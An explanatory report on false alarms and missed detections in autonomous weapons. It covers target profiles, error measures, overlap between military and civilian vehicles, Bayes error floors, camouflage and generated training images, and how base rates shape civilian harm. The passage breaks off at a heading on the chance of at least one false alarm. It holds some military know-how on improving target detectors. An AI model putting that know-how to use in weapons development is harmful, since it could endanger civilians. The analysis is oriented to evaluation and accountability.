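# False alarms and missed targets in autonomous weapons: overlapping target classes, crowded scenes, and how errors are measured and judged

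## How an autonomous weapon recognises a target, and the two ways it can be wrong

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person launches it and usually sets the area, the duration and the type of target. Sensors and software then determine which object the weapon strikes, and when. The target class is the kind of person or object that the user intends the weapon to attack. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the system labels something outside that class as a target. A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to label a member of the class as a target. A system with too many false alarms for its intended use is over-sensitive, and one with too many missed detections is under-sensitive.

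### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is still no broadly agreed definition. The wording above follows what they call the standard view, which the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many scholars share. The American version expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The standard view does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines and missile interceptors that armies have had for decades. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for most purposes and would add detail case by case. The breadth matters little for a study of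 errors, because a pressure plate and a neural network can both fire at the wrong thing or fail to fire at the right one.

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) thought a weapon could still be autonomous if a human told it what to look for. Its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. A United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session clarifies that this includes a weapon that receives only a class of targets and picks the objects within it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the group's characterisation as "workable and principled".

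None of this wording is treaty law. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the instrument's legal status as unsettled.

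A decision-support system, by contrast, suggests or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the consequences of a false alarm in the two systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. When decision-support software makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated output over their own judgement, weakens this safeguard.

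The same machine can also belong to either category, depending on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and in auto-fire mode, the system engages it on its own.

### From sensor data to attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Suppose its target class is armoured vehicles. When a vehicle comes into view, the drone's infrared camera records a patch of warm pixels, and the drone must classify the vehicle from those pixels alone.

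*Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes automatic target recognition, the software chain that turns such an image into a point to shoot at. The software first filters the image, then detects a region that seems to contain an object and assigns the object to a class. Most current systems do the detection and classification at once with a convolutional neural network, a program trained on thousands of annotated images to match pixel patterns to classes. For the vehicle, the network outputs a rectangle around it (the bounding box), a class label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

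The system treats an object as a target if its score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the vehicle becomes a target when it scores 0.86 as an armoured vehicle, but the munition flies on when it scores 0.74. Someone has to check how often objects with a given score really are armoured vehicles, because a score of 0.86 does not necessarily mean that 86 in 100 are. If several objects pass the threshold, the software ranks them. It then chooses an aimpoint, and the munition attacks if its other conditions, such as the limits of its area, allow it.

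A missed detection can start anywhere along this chain. Smoke may hide the vehicle from the camera, the detection step may miss it, the classifier may label it a lorry, or the correct label may get too low a score. The result is the same in each case, but an engineer needs to know the cause to fix the system.

A weapon can recognise its target correctly and still miss. Karlson and colleagues fed a detector's output to a simulated gun turret that aimed at stationary targets 500 to 3,000 metres away, and found that the detector was a significant source of aiming error. A weapon may therefore pick the right vehicle but hit whatever is beside it, and a count of false alarms would not include that strike.

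### The target profile

A weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target. Richard Moyes set out the idea in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons. In every such weapon, on his account, sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the data fit the profile. Many landmines use a profile based on weight, and certain anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source. Some torpedoes use an acoustic signature, and some missile-defence systems use a radar signature.

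Pressure-activated mines show how a weapon's target profile can differ from its intended target. States define an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person is present, close by or in contact with it. But a pressure plate senses only weight, and in Article 36's example the mine's profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms. An enemy soldier, a farmer, a goat and a car all fit that profile. An anti-vehicle mine works in the same way, with a profile of more than 150 kilograms. That excludes most people on foot, but a bus and an army lorry both fit.

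The set of things the user means to hit overlaps with the set of things that will trigger the weapon, but the extent of the overlap varies a great deal. A system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might respond to almost nothing else. In an inhabited place, most of what sets off the 10-kilogram mine may be things the user did not mean to hit. The weapon cannot distinguish between intended and unintended triggers, since both produce the same data. Moyes adds that an unintended outcome becomes more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it meets.

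A very narrow profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not fit it closely enough, such as a tank at an unusual angle to the camera. A crude profile catches more of the intended targets but also more of everything else. Better sensors can reduce both errors at once, but only as far as targets and non-targets give off different data. Where the classes overlap, no setting separates them fully.

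Article 36 asks that commanders know everything that falls within the profile, including things they don't want to hit. Its example is a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. Testers who tried it only on armoured vehicles could truthfully report that it finds armoured vehicles, but a commander who concluded that it attacks *only* armoured vehicles would be wrong, and might release it over a road with civilian traffic. Anyone can state a mine's profile in one line, but a trained neural network's profile is spread over many learned parameters, and the objects that set it off by mistake may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice.

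### Four outcomes, and how to measure them

Each object the system examines either belongs to the target class or does not, and the system either labels it a target or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | System labels it a target | System does not label it a target |
|---|---|---|
| **In the target class** | True positive | Missed detection (false negative) |
| **Outside the target class** | False alarm (false positive) | True negative |

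Three measures come from these counts:

- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + missed detections). This is the share of real targets that the system labels as targets.
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + true negatives). This is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets.
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false alarms). This is the share of the objects it labels as targets that really are targets.

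Suppose that a weapon examines 200 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers, the target class. The system labels 16 of the launchers and 9 of the other 180 vehicles as targets. Its recall is 16/20, or 80 per cent, its false alarm rate is 9/180, or 5 per cent, and its precision is 16/25, or 64 per cent. More than a third of the vehicles that this weapon would attack are the wrong ones, even though the false alarm rate is only 5 per cent, because non-targets outnumber launchers nine to one. Precision gets worse as the share of real targets (the base rate) falls.

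People often report a single figure instead, accuracy, which is the share of all objects the system labels correctly. Here that is (16 + 171)/200, or 93.5 per cent. Two other systems could each make 13 mistakes on the same 200 vehicles and have the same accuracy.

| System | Missed detections | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 4 | 9 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 93.5% |
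| B | 13 | 0 | 35% | 0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| C | 0 | 13 | 100% | 7.2% | 61% | 93.5% |

System B misses most of the launchers but attacks no other vehicles. System C finds every launcher but also attacks 13 other vehicles. A device that never labelled anything a target would classify 180 of the 200 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent.

The value of each measure also applies only at one threshold. When testers raise the threshold, recall can only fall or stay level, because the number of real targets is fixed and the number that pass cannot grow. The same is true of the false alarm rate. Precision can rise or fall, as Karlson and colleagues note, because both the number of correct detections and the total number of detections can change.

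The terms have a slightly different meaning in tests of image detectors. Such a test counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by enough. Testers measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with the right label but too little overlap therefore counts as a false positive. The required overlap makes a large difference to the score. Karlson and colleagues scored a detector on drone images by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It was about 91 per cent when they required an overlap of 0.5 and about 76 per cent when they required 0.75.

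True negatives are also hard to count in these tests, because an image contains no natural list of the things a detector rightly ignored. Without that count, testers can't calculate the false alarm rate as a percentage of non-targets, so some count false alarms per image or per square kilometre instead. Those figures are useful, but readers can compare them with a percentage only if they know how many non-targets each image or square kilometre contained.

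### Who bears each error

A false alarm mainly harms people who had no part in choosing the weapon. These can be civilians, or soldiers on the user's own side who drive vehicles that resemble targets or have strayed into the area. A missed detection harms the user and the people the weapon defends, such as the crew of a ship whose automatic gun fails to recognise an incoming missile.

A false alarm can also harm the weapon's user. If a munition that can strike only once hits a civilian lorry, it has also failed to hit the tank behind it. Still, false alarms and missed targets mostly harm different people, so a count of total errors should not treat them alike. A navy may reasonably accept a few wasted shots at debris over an empty sea to stop every missile. The same preference in a weapon that searches a town for vehicles would shift the risk from the user to the residents.

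### What these weapons attack now

According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026 version), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. These weapons include close-in weapon systems, which shoot down threats at short range, active protection systems, which do the same for vehicles, and some loitering and sensor-fused munitions. Most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and their effects led states to prohibit or restrict them.

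Low civilian harm from these systems is therefore weak evidence of how well they would tell targets apart in a crowded place, since few have been used in one. The ICRC also sees armed forces widening the range of targets and situations in which they use them, and two recent cases from Ukraine go well beyond the pattern it describes.

Ukraine tested fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut in about 2024. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays an account from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker's chief executive. He said quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a mode in which they were meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. This is thin evidence of the weapon's accuracy because it comes from the manufacturer, relies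 on an inspection afterwards, and includes no count of what the drones passed over or hit by mistake. If "any target" meant any person or vehicle, false alarms could be avoided only if the area contained no people or vehicles other than legitimate targets.

The other case is a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, describes it as fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, the deaths were probably not the result of a false alarm. The drone seems to have hit an obstacle on the way, and nothing suggests that its software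 mistook the people for propane tanks. Recognition error rates exclude this kind of harm, as well as the deaths of bystanders when a weapon strikes its intended target.

They also do not show whether the user chose a lawful target class. The rule of distinction requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Other legal duties also apply, but this rule alone can make an attack unlawful even when the system labels the target correctly. For example, a system whose target class is "soldier" would still match a soldier who has surrendered, and a tester would record a true positive even though the law forbids the attack.

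## Defining the target class when it overlaps with other objects

An evaluation of an autonomous weapon starts with a written definition of its target class. The definition states what belongs to the class and lists the non-targets that look most like a target to the weapon's sensors. Testers need this list because the error rate depends on which non-targets the test includes. For example, a weapon that attacks military trucks will produce few false alarms if the only other objects in the trial are cows.

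Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to attack the trucks that supply an enemy brigade. The definition might begin like this:

- In the class: cargo and fuel trucks that the enemy's armed forces are using.
- Outside the class: all other vehicles, and all people, animals and buildings.
- Most similar excluded objects: civilian trucks of the same make, fire engines, aid-convoy trucks, old army trucks that farmers have bought, and the user's own trucks.

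This definition records what people mean by the class, but the weapon responds to whatever fits its target profile. Missile-defence systems have hit civilian aircraft because the aircraft fit the profile (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021, *Target profiles and labels*). The list of look-alikes should therefore include anything that fits the profile, even if no person would mistake it for a target.

Public image collections often leave out the look-alikes that matter most. *Military and Civilian Vehicles Classification* (Singal and Rao, 2021) contains 6,772 images of military trucks, tanks, aircraft and helicopters, and of civilian cars and aircraft. It has no class for civilian trucks, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a system can tell a military truck from a civilian one. The Military Vehicle Remote Sensing Dataset (2024), a satellite collection of 32,626 labelled vehicles, has one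 civilian class and four military ones, but its images show military sites, where civilian traffic may differ from that in a town.

A test can also merge the classes that a weapon would have to separate. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from two military test sites. They wanted to know whether detectors trained on civilian images could find people and vehicles in military scenes, so they put tanks, army trucks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class. That was reasonable for their question, but it means that finding a family car counts as much as finding a T-72 tank, and even a perfect score would not show whether a detector can tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

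Some look-alikes are found only by studying a system's mistakes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to speed up that work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The method uses a vision-language model, a network that links images with text, to group test images by their surroundings. A second model describes what the images in each group have in common, and an engineer can then see which groups contain many errors. In a test on photographs of dogs, the method found defects that the researchers had added on purpose. On military vehicles, its descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers conclude that it cannot yet replace human inspection. The classifier they examined on 289 vehicle images from Ukraine was right 81 and 88 per cent of the time in two videos but 45 per cent in a third, depending on video quality. A list of look-alikes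 drawn up from clear footage may therefore be too short for blurred footage.

### Where overlap comes from

Class overlap occurs when members of different classes produce the same sensor data, so no rule can fully separate them. It has several causes, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar cause of overlap is similar appearance. Many military trucks share a chassis and cab with civilian models from makers such as Iveco, Tatra and Kamaz, as Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*. They added 1,860 images of military vehicles to the trucks in CIFAR-10, a public collection of very small photographs, and trained an experimental network and a conventional one to separate military from civilian. Some of the civilian trucks that the experimental network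 labelled as military look like army vehicles. The conventional network also labelled trucks with white cabs as military, although armies seldom use white cabs.

Fire engines were another problem. Maksimovic and colleagues suspect that the networks associated red with military vehicles because some training images showed tanks and artillery with a red flame at the muzzle. Looking through the errors can suggest such a cause but can't confirm it. In a follow-up, *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), the experimental network tended to label trucks as military if they had dark cabs or towed long green loads, though there were too few images for firm conclusions. Evaluators can still use both studies to add specific objects to the list, such as a green milk tanker.

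Other military objects are identical to civilian ones and differ only in use. A fuel truck that supplies a brigade may be the same model and colour as one that supplies petrol stations. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) sorts vehicles from combat videos into three classes, which include fuel trucks, general-purpose trucks and unarmoured "militarized cars". A better camera would not separate these from civilian vehicles of the same model, because their cargo, driver or destination makes them military. The law can treat such a vehicle as a military objective because of its use, so an evaluator can't simply leave it out of the target class.

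A person's status can also change while their appearance stays much the same. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. *Military objects in military environments* (Shatnawi, 2025) provides 7,985 images with four classes: tanks, drones, soldiers and people. It has no separate class for soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded, so a detector trained on these images has no label for them except "soldier" or "people". (The dataset's description also calls the "people" class "civilians", although the two terms don't mean the same thing.) Some signs of surrender are visible, such as raised hands. But a soldier lying still may be wounded, asleep or taking aim, and one infrared image may not show which. A person's status may also change between the start of a munition's dive and its arrival, making an initially correct label wrong.

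The last cause is disagreement among the people who label the training images. If they give near-identical objects different labels, a network can't match all the labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a version of CIFAR-10 in which 47 to 63 people labelled each image. They worked from images already shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which made the task harder and the labels less certain.

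Labellers may disagree because the image contains too little information or because they understand the class differently. For example, two people looking at a sharp photograph of an armed police truck may differ on whether it is military. Higher resolution helps when the image is unclear, and a more precise written definition helps when the class is, so it helps to ask labellers why they chose a label. The same disagreement will affect any later check that compares the weapon's decisions with human labels.

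### Why overlap produces both errors

Suppose that a classifier gives each truck a score, and that a higher score means that the truck looks more military. Civilian trucks have an average score of 0 and military trucks an average of 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two thirds of the trucks in each group score within 1 point of their group's average. (These scores do not run from 0 to 1 like the confidence scores of a detector, but only their order matters here.)

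With a threshold of 1, halfway between the averages, about 16 per cent of civilian trucks score above it and become false alarms, and about 16 per cent of military trucks score below it and become missed detections. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed detections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 63% | 1% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 98% |
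| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 37% |

A commander who will accept a false alarm rate of no more than 1 per cent has to set the threshold at 2.33. That is above the average score of the military trucks, so the weapon finds only about 37 per cent of them (its recall). To find 99 per cent of the military trucks, the commander would have to accept that the weapon labels 63 per cent of civilian trucks as targets.

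Now suppose a better classifier puts the average score for military trucks at 4, which is 4 points above the civilian average. The civilian scores have not changed, so the threshold for a 1 per cent false alarm rate is still 2.33. But that threshold is now 1.67 standard deviations below the military average, so recall is about 95 per cent. Wider separation reduces both errors at once, which changing the threshold cannot do.

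Real scores are less tidy, and an average can hide a small group of objects that closely resemble the target. If one civilian truck in 20 is an old army truck that scores the same as the military trucks now in service, about 95 per cent of these old trucks score above 2.33, even with the averages 4 apart. The overall false alarm rate is then about 5.7 per cent, and old army trucks account for more than four fifths of the false alarms. A tester who left them out of the trial would have measured a rate of 1 per cent. The number of wrong attacks also depends on how many civilian trucks the weapon encounters.

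### The error floor

If 100 trucks all give exactly the same sensor data, and 70 are military and 30 are civilian, any fixed rule that relies on those data must give all 100 the same label. Labeling them "military" produces the fewest errors, but it still mislabels the 30 civilian trucks.

Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on given data the Bayes error. To calculate it, let η(x) be the chance that an object with sensor data x is a target. The best possible rule picks the likelier label each time, so its chance of error on that object is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The Bayes error is the average of this smaller number over all the objects:

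Bayes error = average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}

In the example with averages 2 apart, if there are as many military as civilian trucks and the score is the only information available, the lowest possible error rate is 16 per cent. A larger network or more training images may bring a system closer to that rate but can't take it lower.

The floor limits the total number of errors, however they divide between false alarms and missed detections. If only one truck in ten is military, the floor in the same example falls to about 7 per cent, but the rule that achieves it misses about 54 per cent of the military trucks. This is because labelling a doubtful truck as civilian is usually right when most trucks are civilian. A designer can still reduce false alarms alone, even to zero if the weapon never fires.

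Nobody knows η(x) exactly for real images, so researchers estimate it, for example by having many people label each image and taking the share who say "target". If 35 of 50 labellers call a truck military, the estimate of η is 0.7 and the image adds 0.3 to the average. Ushio and colleagues prove that this method underestimates the floor on average when each image has few labels. With one label per image, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated floor is zero however ambiguous the images are. Most military image collections have no published record of repeated labels, so a team that wants to estimate the floor would have to commission them.

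Having many labels does not guarantee a good estimate of the lowest achievable error, or floor, either. When Ushio and colleagues applied the method to the labels that people gave to the shrunken CIFAR-10 images, the estimated floor was higher than the error of an existing network, which got only 0.05 per cent of the images wrong on a two-class version of the task. A true floor can't be higher than an error rate that some system has achieved. They attribute the result to the collection's original labels, which in effect describe the full-size pictures, where people could more easily tell what they were looking at. Disagreement among labellers is therefore a useful warning of overlap but a poor measure of the best performance a machine could reach.

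The floor depends on the data used, so new information can lower it. Suppose the munition carries a second sensor that separates the two kinds of truck as well as the first does, and that the two sensors' errors are independent. Combining their scores moves the averages from 2 to about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The two error rates at the halfway threshold each fall from 16 to about 8 per cent, and recall at a 1 per cent false alarm rate rises from 37 to about 69 per cent. Moving the averages 4 standard deviations apart would take four such sensors. Independent errors are hard to achieve, because two cameras side by side will misclassify many of the same trucks. An infrared camera adds new information, but the engine heat it detects is also present in civilian trucks.

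When trucks differ only in how they are used, a new sensor helps if it reveals that use. For example, hours of surveillance might show that a truck picked up cargo at an ammunition depot. Such context can distinguish vehicles that look identical, but it can also cause errors when a network trained on it in one place is used in another.

Shaya (2026) measured this effect in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. Shaya trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. A random guess would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

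| Part of the image used | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A network named vehicles correctly three times out of four in the scenes it was trained on, even with the vehicle blanked out. It had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. This reduced its accuracy in new scenes, where removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The networks never had to separate targets from non-targets, so these figures are not error rates for a weapon, but they show that an evaluator should test any use of context in places the training data did not cover.

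### Camouflage and generated training images

Camouflage is designed to make classes overlap. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 303 of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the vehicle types and over a range of required box overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

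The score fell from 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Foliage lowered it most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4). Multi-spectral covers lowered it less (75.4), though Stein and colleagues could find photographs of only four vehicle types under these covers. The vehicles were mostly close to the camera and still plainly visible. The difficulty was telling the types apart, because six of the seven have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and branches hide the details that distinguish them.

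Whether that confusion matters depends on the target class. Confusing an American M1A2 with a German Leopard 2 makes no difference if the weapon may attack any tank, but it could kill the user's own tank crews if their army drives Leopards. The test contained no civilian vehicles, so the fall of 30 points does not show how often the detector would label a tractor under a tarpaulin as a tank. The result also comes from a single detector and close-up photographs taken at ground level, and a drone's view from above could be harder or easier.

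Stein and colleagues then used image-generating software to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. The best version raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 and left the score on uncamouflaged ones about the same. Simply drawing black bars across the training photographs raised the camouflaged-vehicle score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles, whatever hid them. The test photographs did not change, so they must have contained information that the first detector had not learned to use. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss further training could remove and how much is an error floor.

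Generated images can also make up for a shortage of ordinary photographs. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, adapted an image generator to each of 15 types of military vehicle, using either 8 or 24 real photographs per type. They produced 150 new images per type and trained a detector on various mixtures. They also tried pictures rendered from 3D models, and had the generator follow outlines taken from those models. They tested the detector on 449 real photographs, with a required box overlap of 0.5.

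| Training images | mAP with 8 real photographs per type | mAP with 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from 3D outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and 3D renderings | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Generated images added 8 points when real photographs were very scarce and less than 3 when there were 24 of each type. Sixteen more real photographs per type added 20 points, more than any of the artificial mixtures in the table. Most of the gain was in classification, since the vehicles were large in the frame and easy to locate.

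The 15 types include DAF and Scania military trucks but no civilian trucks. A detector trained this way learns to separate a military Scania from a howitzer, which is much easier than separating it from a civilian Scania. The method could in principle also supply images of look-alikes, which would be a more useful experiment for a weapon. That could still only bring a detector closer to the floor, because generated images can't add a difference that the weapon's sensor does not record.

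### Objects that belong to none of the known classes

No list of excluded objects can cover everything a weapon will meet in the field, and some classifiers have no output for "none of these". Suppose a network has three classes: tank, howitzer and military truck. It calculates a raw score for each class, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all three. If a combine harvester gets raw scores of 1 for tank, 3 for howitzer and 0 for truck, the shares are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. A munition with a threshold of 0.8 would treat the harvester as a howitzer.

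Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of −9, −7 and −10, a poor match for all three classes, would give the same shares. A high share for howitzer means only that the object resembles a howitzer more than a tank or a truck, and it may not closely resemble any of the three.

Many detectors score each class separately and can report no detections. They have to learn when to do so from images without targets, which are often scarce. Only 130 of the 6,772 images that Singal and Rao collected contain none of their six classes.

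The effect of leaving such images out is clearest in work on camouflaged objects, mostly animals. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPC16K, a collection of 16,245 images. Its test set has 5,210 images with a camouflaged object, 1,000 of empty background and 2,000 with an object that is not camouflaged. Chen and colleagues counted how often three existing detectors wrongly reported a camouflaged object. They then retrained the detectors on 8,035 images, more than half of them without a camouflaged object, and allowed them to output "background" or "object that is not camouflaged".

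| Detector | Empty background, original | Empty background, retrained | Object not camouflaged, original | Object not camouflaged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDiffusion | 95.3% | 8.4% | 100% | 18.2% |
| RUN | 94.8% | 7.6% | 100% | 21.8% |
| USCNet | 20.2% | 17.9% | 78.4% | 32.1% |

The detectors CamoDiffusion and RUN reported a camouflaged object in almost every image, whether or not it contained one. Their developers had assumed that every image would contain an object, and standard tests did not penalise this because they measured only how well a detector traced the object's outline. USCNet did better from the start, and its accompanying dataset already included empty backgrounds.

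Retraining did not remove the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. Chen and colleagues' own detector, OPCNet, correctly classified 93 per cent of the images with a camouflaged object but wrongly reported a camouflaged object in 18.1 per cent of the images with a plainly visible one. Another retrained detector, VSCode, had a lower false alarm rate of 9.3 per cent but correctly classified only 85.6 per cent of the images with a camouflaged object.

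These percentages do not transfer to weapons. Spiders and insects are among the most common objects in OPC16K, and nobody has suggested that a deployed weapon uses any of these detectors. The figures for plainly visible objects also count a mistake that may not matter in war, since a system that wrongly labels a tank in the open as camouflaged has still found a tank. The figures for empty backgrounds are more relevant to weapons, because there the detector reports an object that does not exist. Anyone evaluating a weapon should therefore ask how many images without targets the developer used in training and in testing, and whether those images included the look-alikes on the list.

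An "other" class helps with the kinds of object the developer put into it, but may do little for the rest. A network can even fail on vehicle types it was trained on when they are seen under new conditions. Shaya trained networks on radar images of all 40 vehicle types from a shallow angle, 15 degrees below the horizontal, but of only 30 types from a steep angle of 60 degrees. In tests on steep-angle images of the other ten types, the networks identified only 9 per cent correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types. When the training set had no steep-angle images of any type, accuracy on such images was 22.4 per cent, so adding them for most types made recognition worse for the types still missing. The networks had apparently learned to associate the steep angle itself with the 30 types.

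An operator would have had little reason to suspect the problem, because the same networks were correct about 69 per cent of the time on the 30 types. Shaya suggests a check that would work with the existing networks. A radar's viewing angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angles in the training images for each possible type and send the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult during the attack, so its nearest equivalent would be to hold fire, which would mean missing any real target it meets at an unfamiliar angle.

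## Estimating errors when many similar objects are present

To turn an error rate into a number of errors, an evaluator multiplies it by the number of objects the weapon will examine. Suppose an army wants to attack military trucks in an area that contains 20 of them and 10,000 civilian trucks. Its weapon has a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it examines every truck once, the army should expect:

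- 20 × 0.95 = 19 correct detections
- 20 × 0.05 = 1 missed detection
- 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms

On average, the weapon labels 119 trucks as targets, of which only 19 are military, so its precision is 16 per cent. Precision is low because of target profusion, the presence of many objects that resemble the target, whether or not they are targets. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95 per cent of such searches.

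Bayes' rule gives the same precision from the rates alone. Let r be the recall, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, which here is 20/10,020, or about 0.2 per cent.

Precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

= (0.95 × 0.002) ÷ (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.16

The rule is easier to use with odds. Civilian trucks outnumber military ones 500 to 1, and the weapon is 95 times as likely to label a given military truck as it is to label a given civilian one (0.95/0.01). The odds that a labelled truck is military are therefore 95 to 500, or 19 to 100. To reach a precision of 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1, the weapon would have to be 4,500 times as likely to label a military truck as a civilian truck. With recall still at 95 per cent, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.02 per cent, or 2 civilian trucks in 10,000.

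The calculation depends on the mix of civilian trucks in the area. If one in 20 is an old army truck, the false alarm rate rises to about 5.7 per cent, as in the earlier example. The army should expect 570 false alarms, and precision falls to about 3 per cent. It's safer to count each kind of look-alike separately and multiply each count by its own false alarm rate. The counts should also cover what will pass under the sensor during the flight, which may differ greatly from the number of trucks registered in the district.

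The number of wrong attacks also depends on how many times the weapon can strike. A loitering munition that can strike only once attacks the first truck it labels as a target. If it meets the trucks in random order, it examines about 84 of them before it strikes, and the truck it strikes has an 84 per cent chance of being civilian. An army that launched 20 of these munitions should expect about 17 to hit civilian trucks and 3 to hit military ones.

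### When more real targets help

More real targets raise precision if the number of civilian trucks stays the same. A commander might therefore object that this example is unfair, because armies send such weapons to places with many enemy targets.

| Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 190 | 100 | 66% |
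| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 66% |

The number of false alarms stays at 100 in the first three rows because it depends only on the number of civilian trucks and the rate at which the weapon mislabels them. Adding military trucks raises precision, but even at 95 per cent the weapon still mislabels 100 civilian trucks, and their owners are no safer than before. In the last row, the enemy has moved into a region with more civilian trucks, so precision falls even though there are as many military trucks as in the row above.

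The objection is stronger for weapons with few shots. With 2,000 military trucks in the area, each of the 20 single-use munitions examines only about 6 trucks before it strikes, and about 19 of the 20 hit a military truck. Fewer civilian trucks are harmed because the munitions run out before examining many. This limit does not apply to a weapon that can return to base and rearm.

### The chance of at least one false alarm

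When even one wrong attack is unacceptable, as it is if the non-targets are airliners, the chance of at least one false alarm is more useful than the expected number of false alarms.

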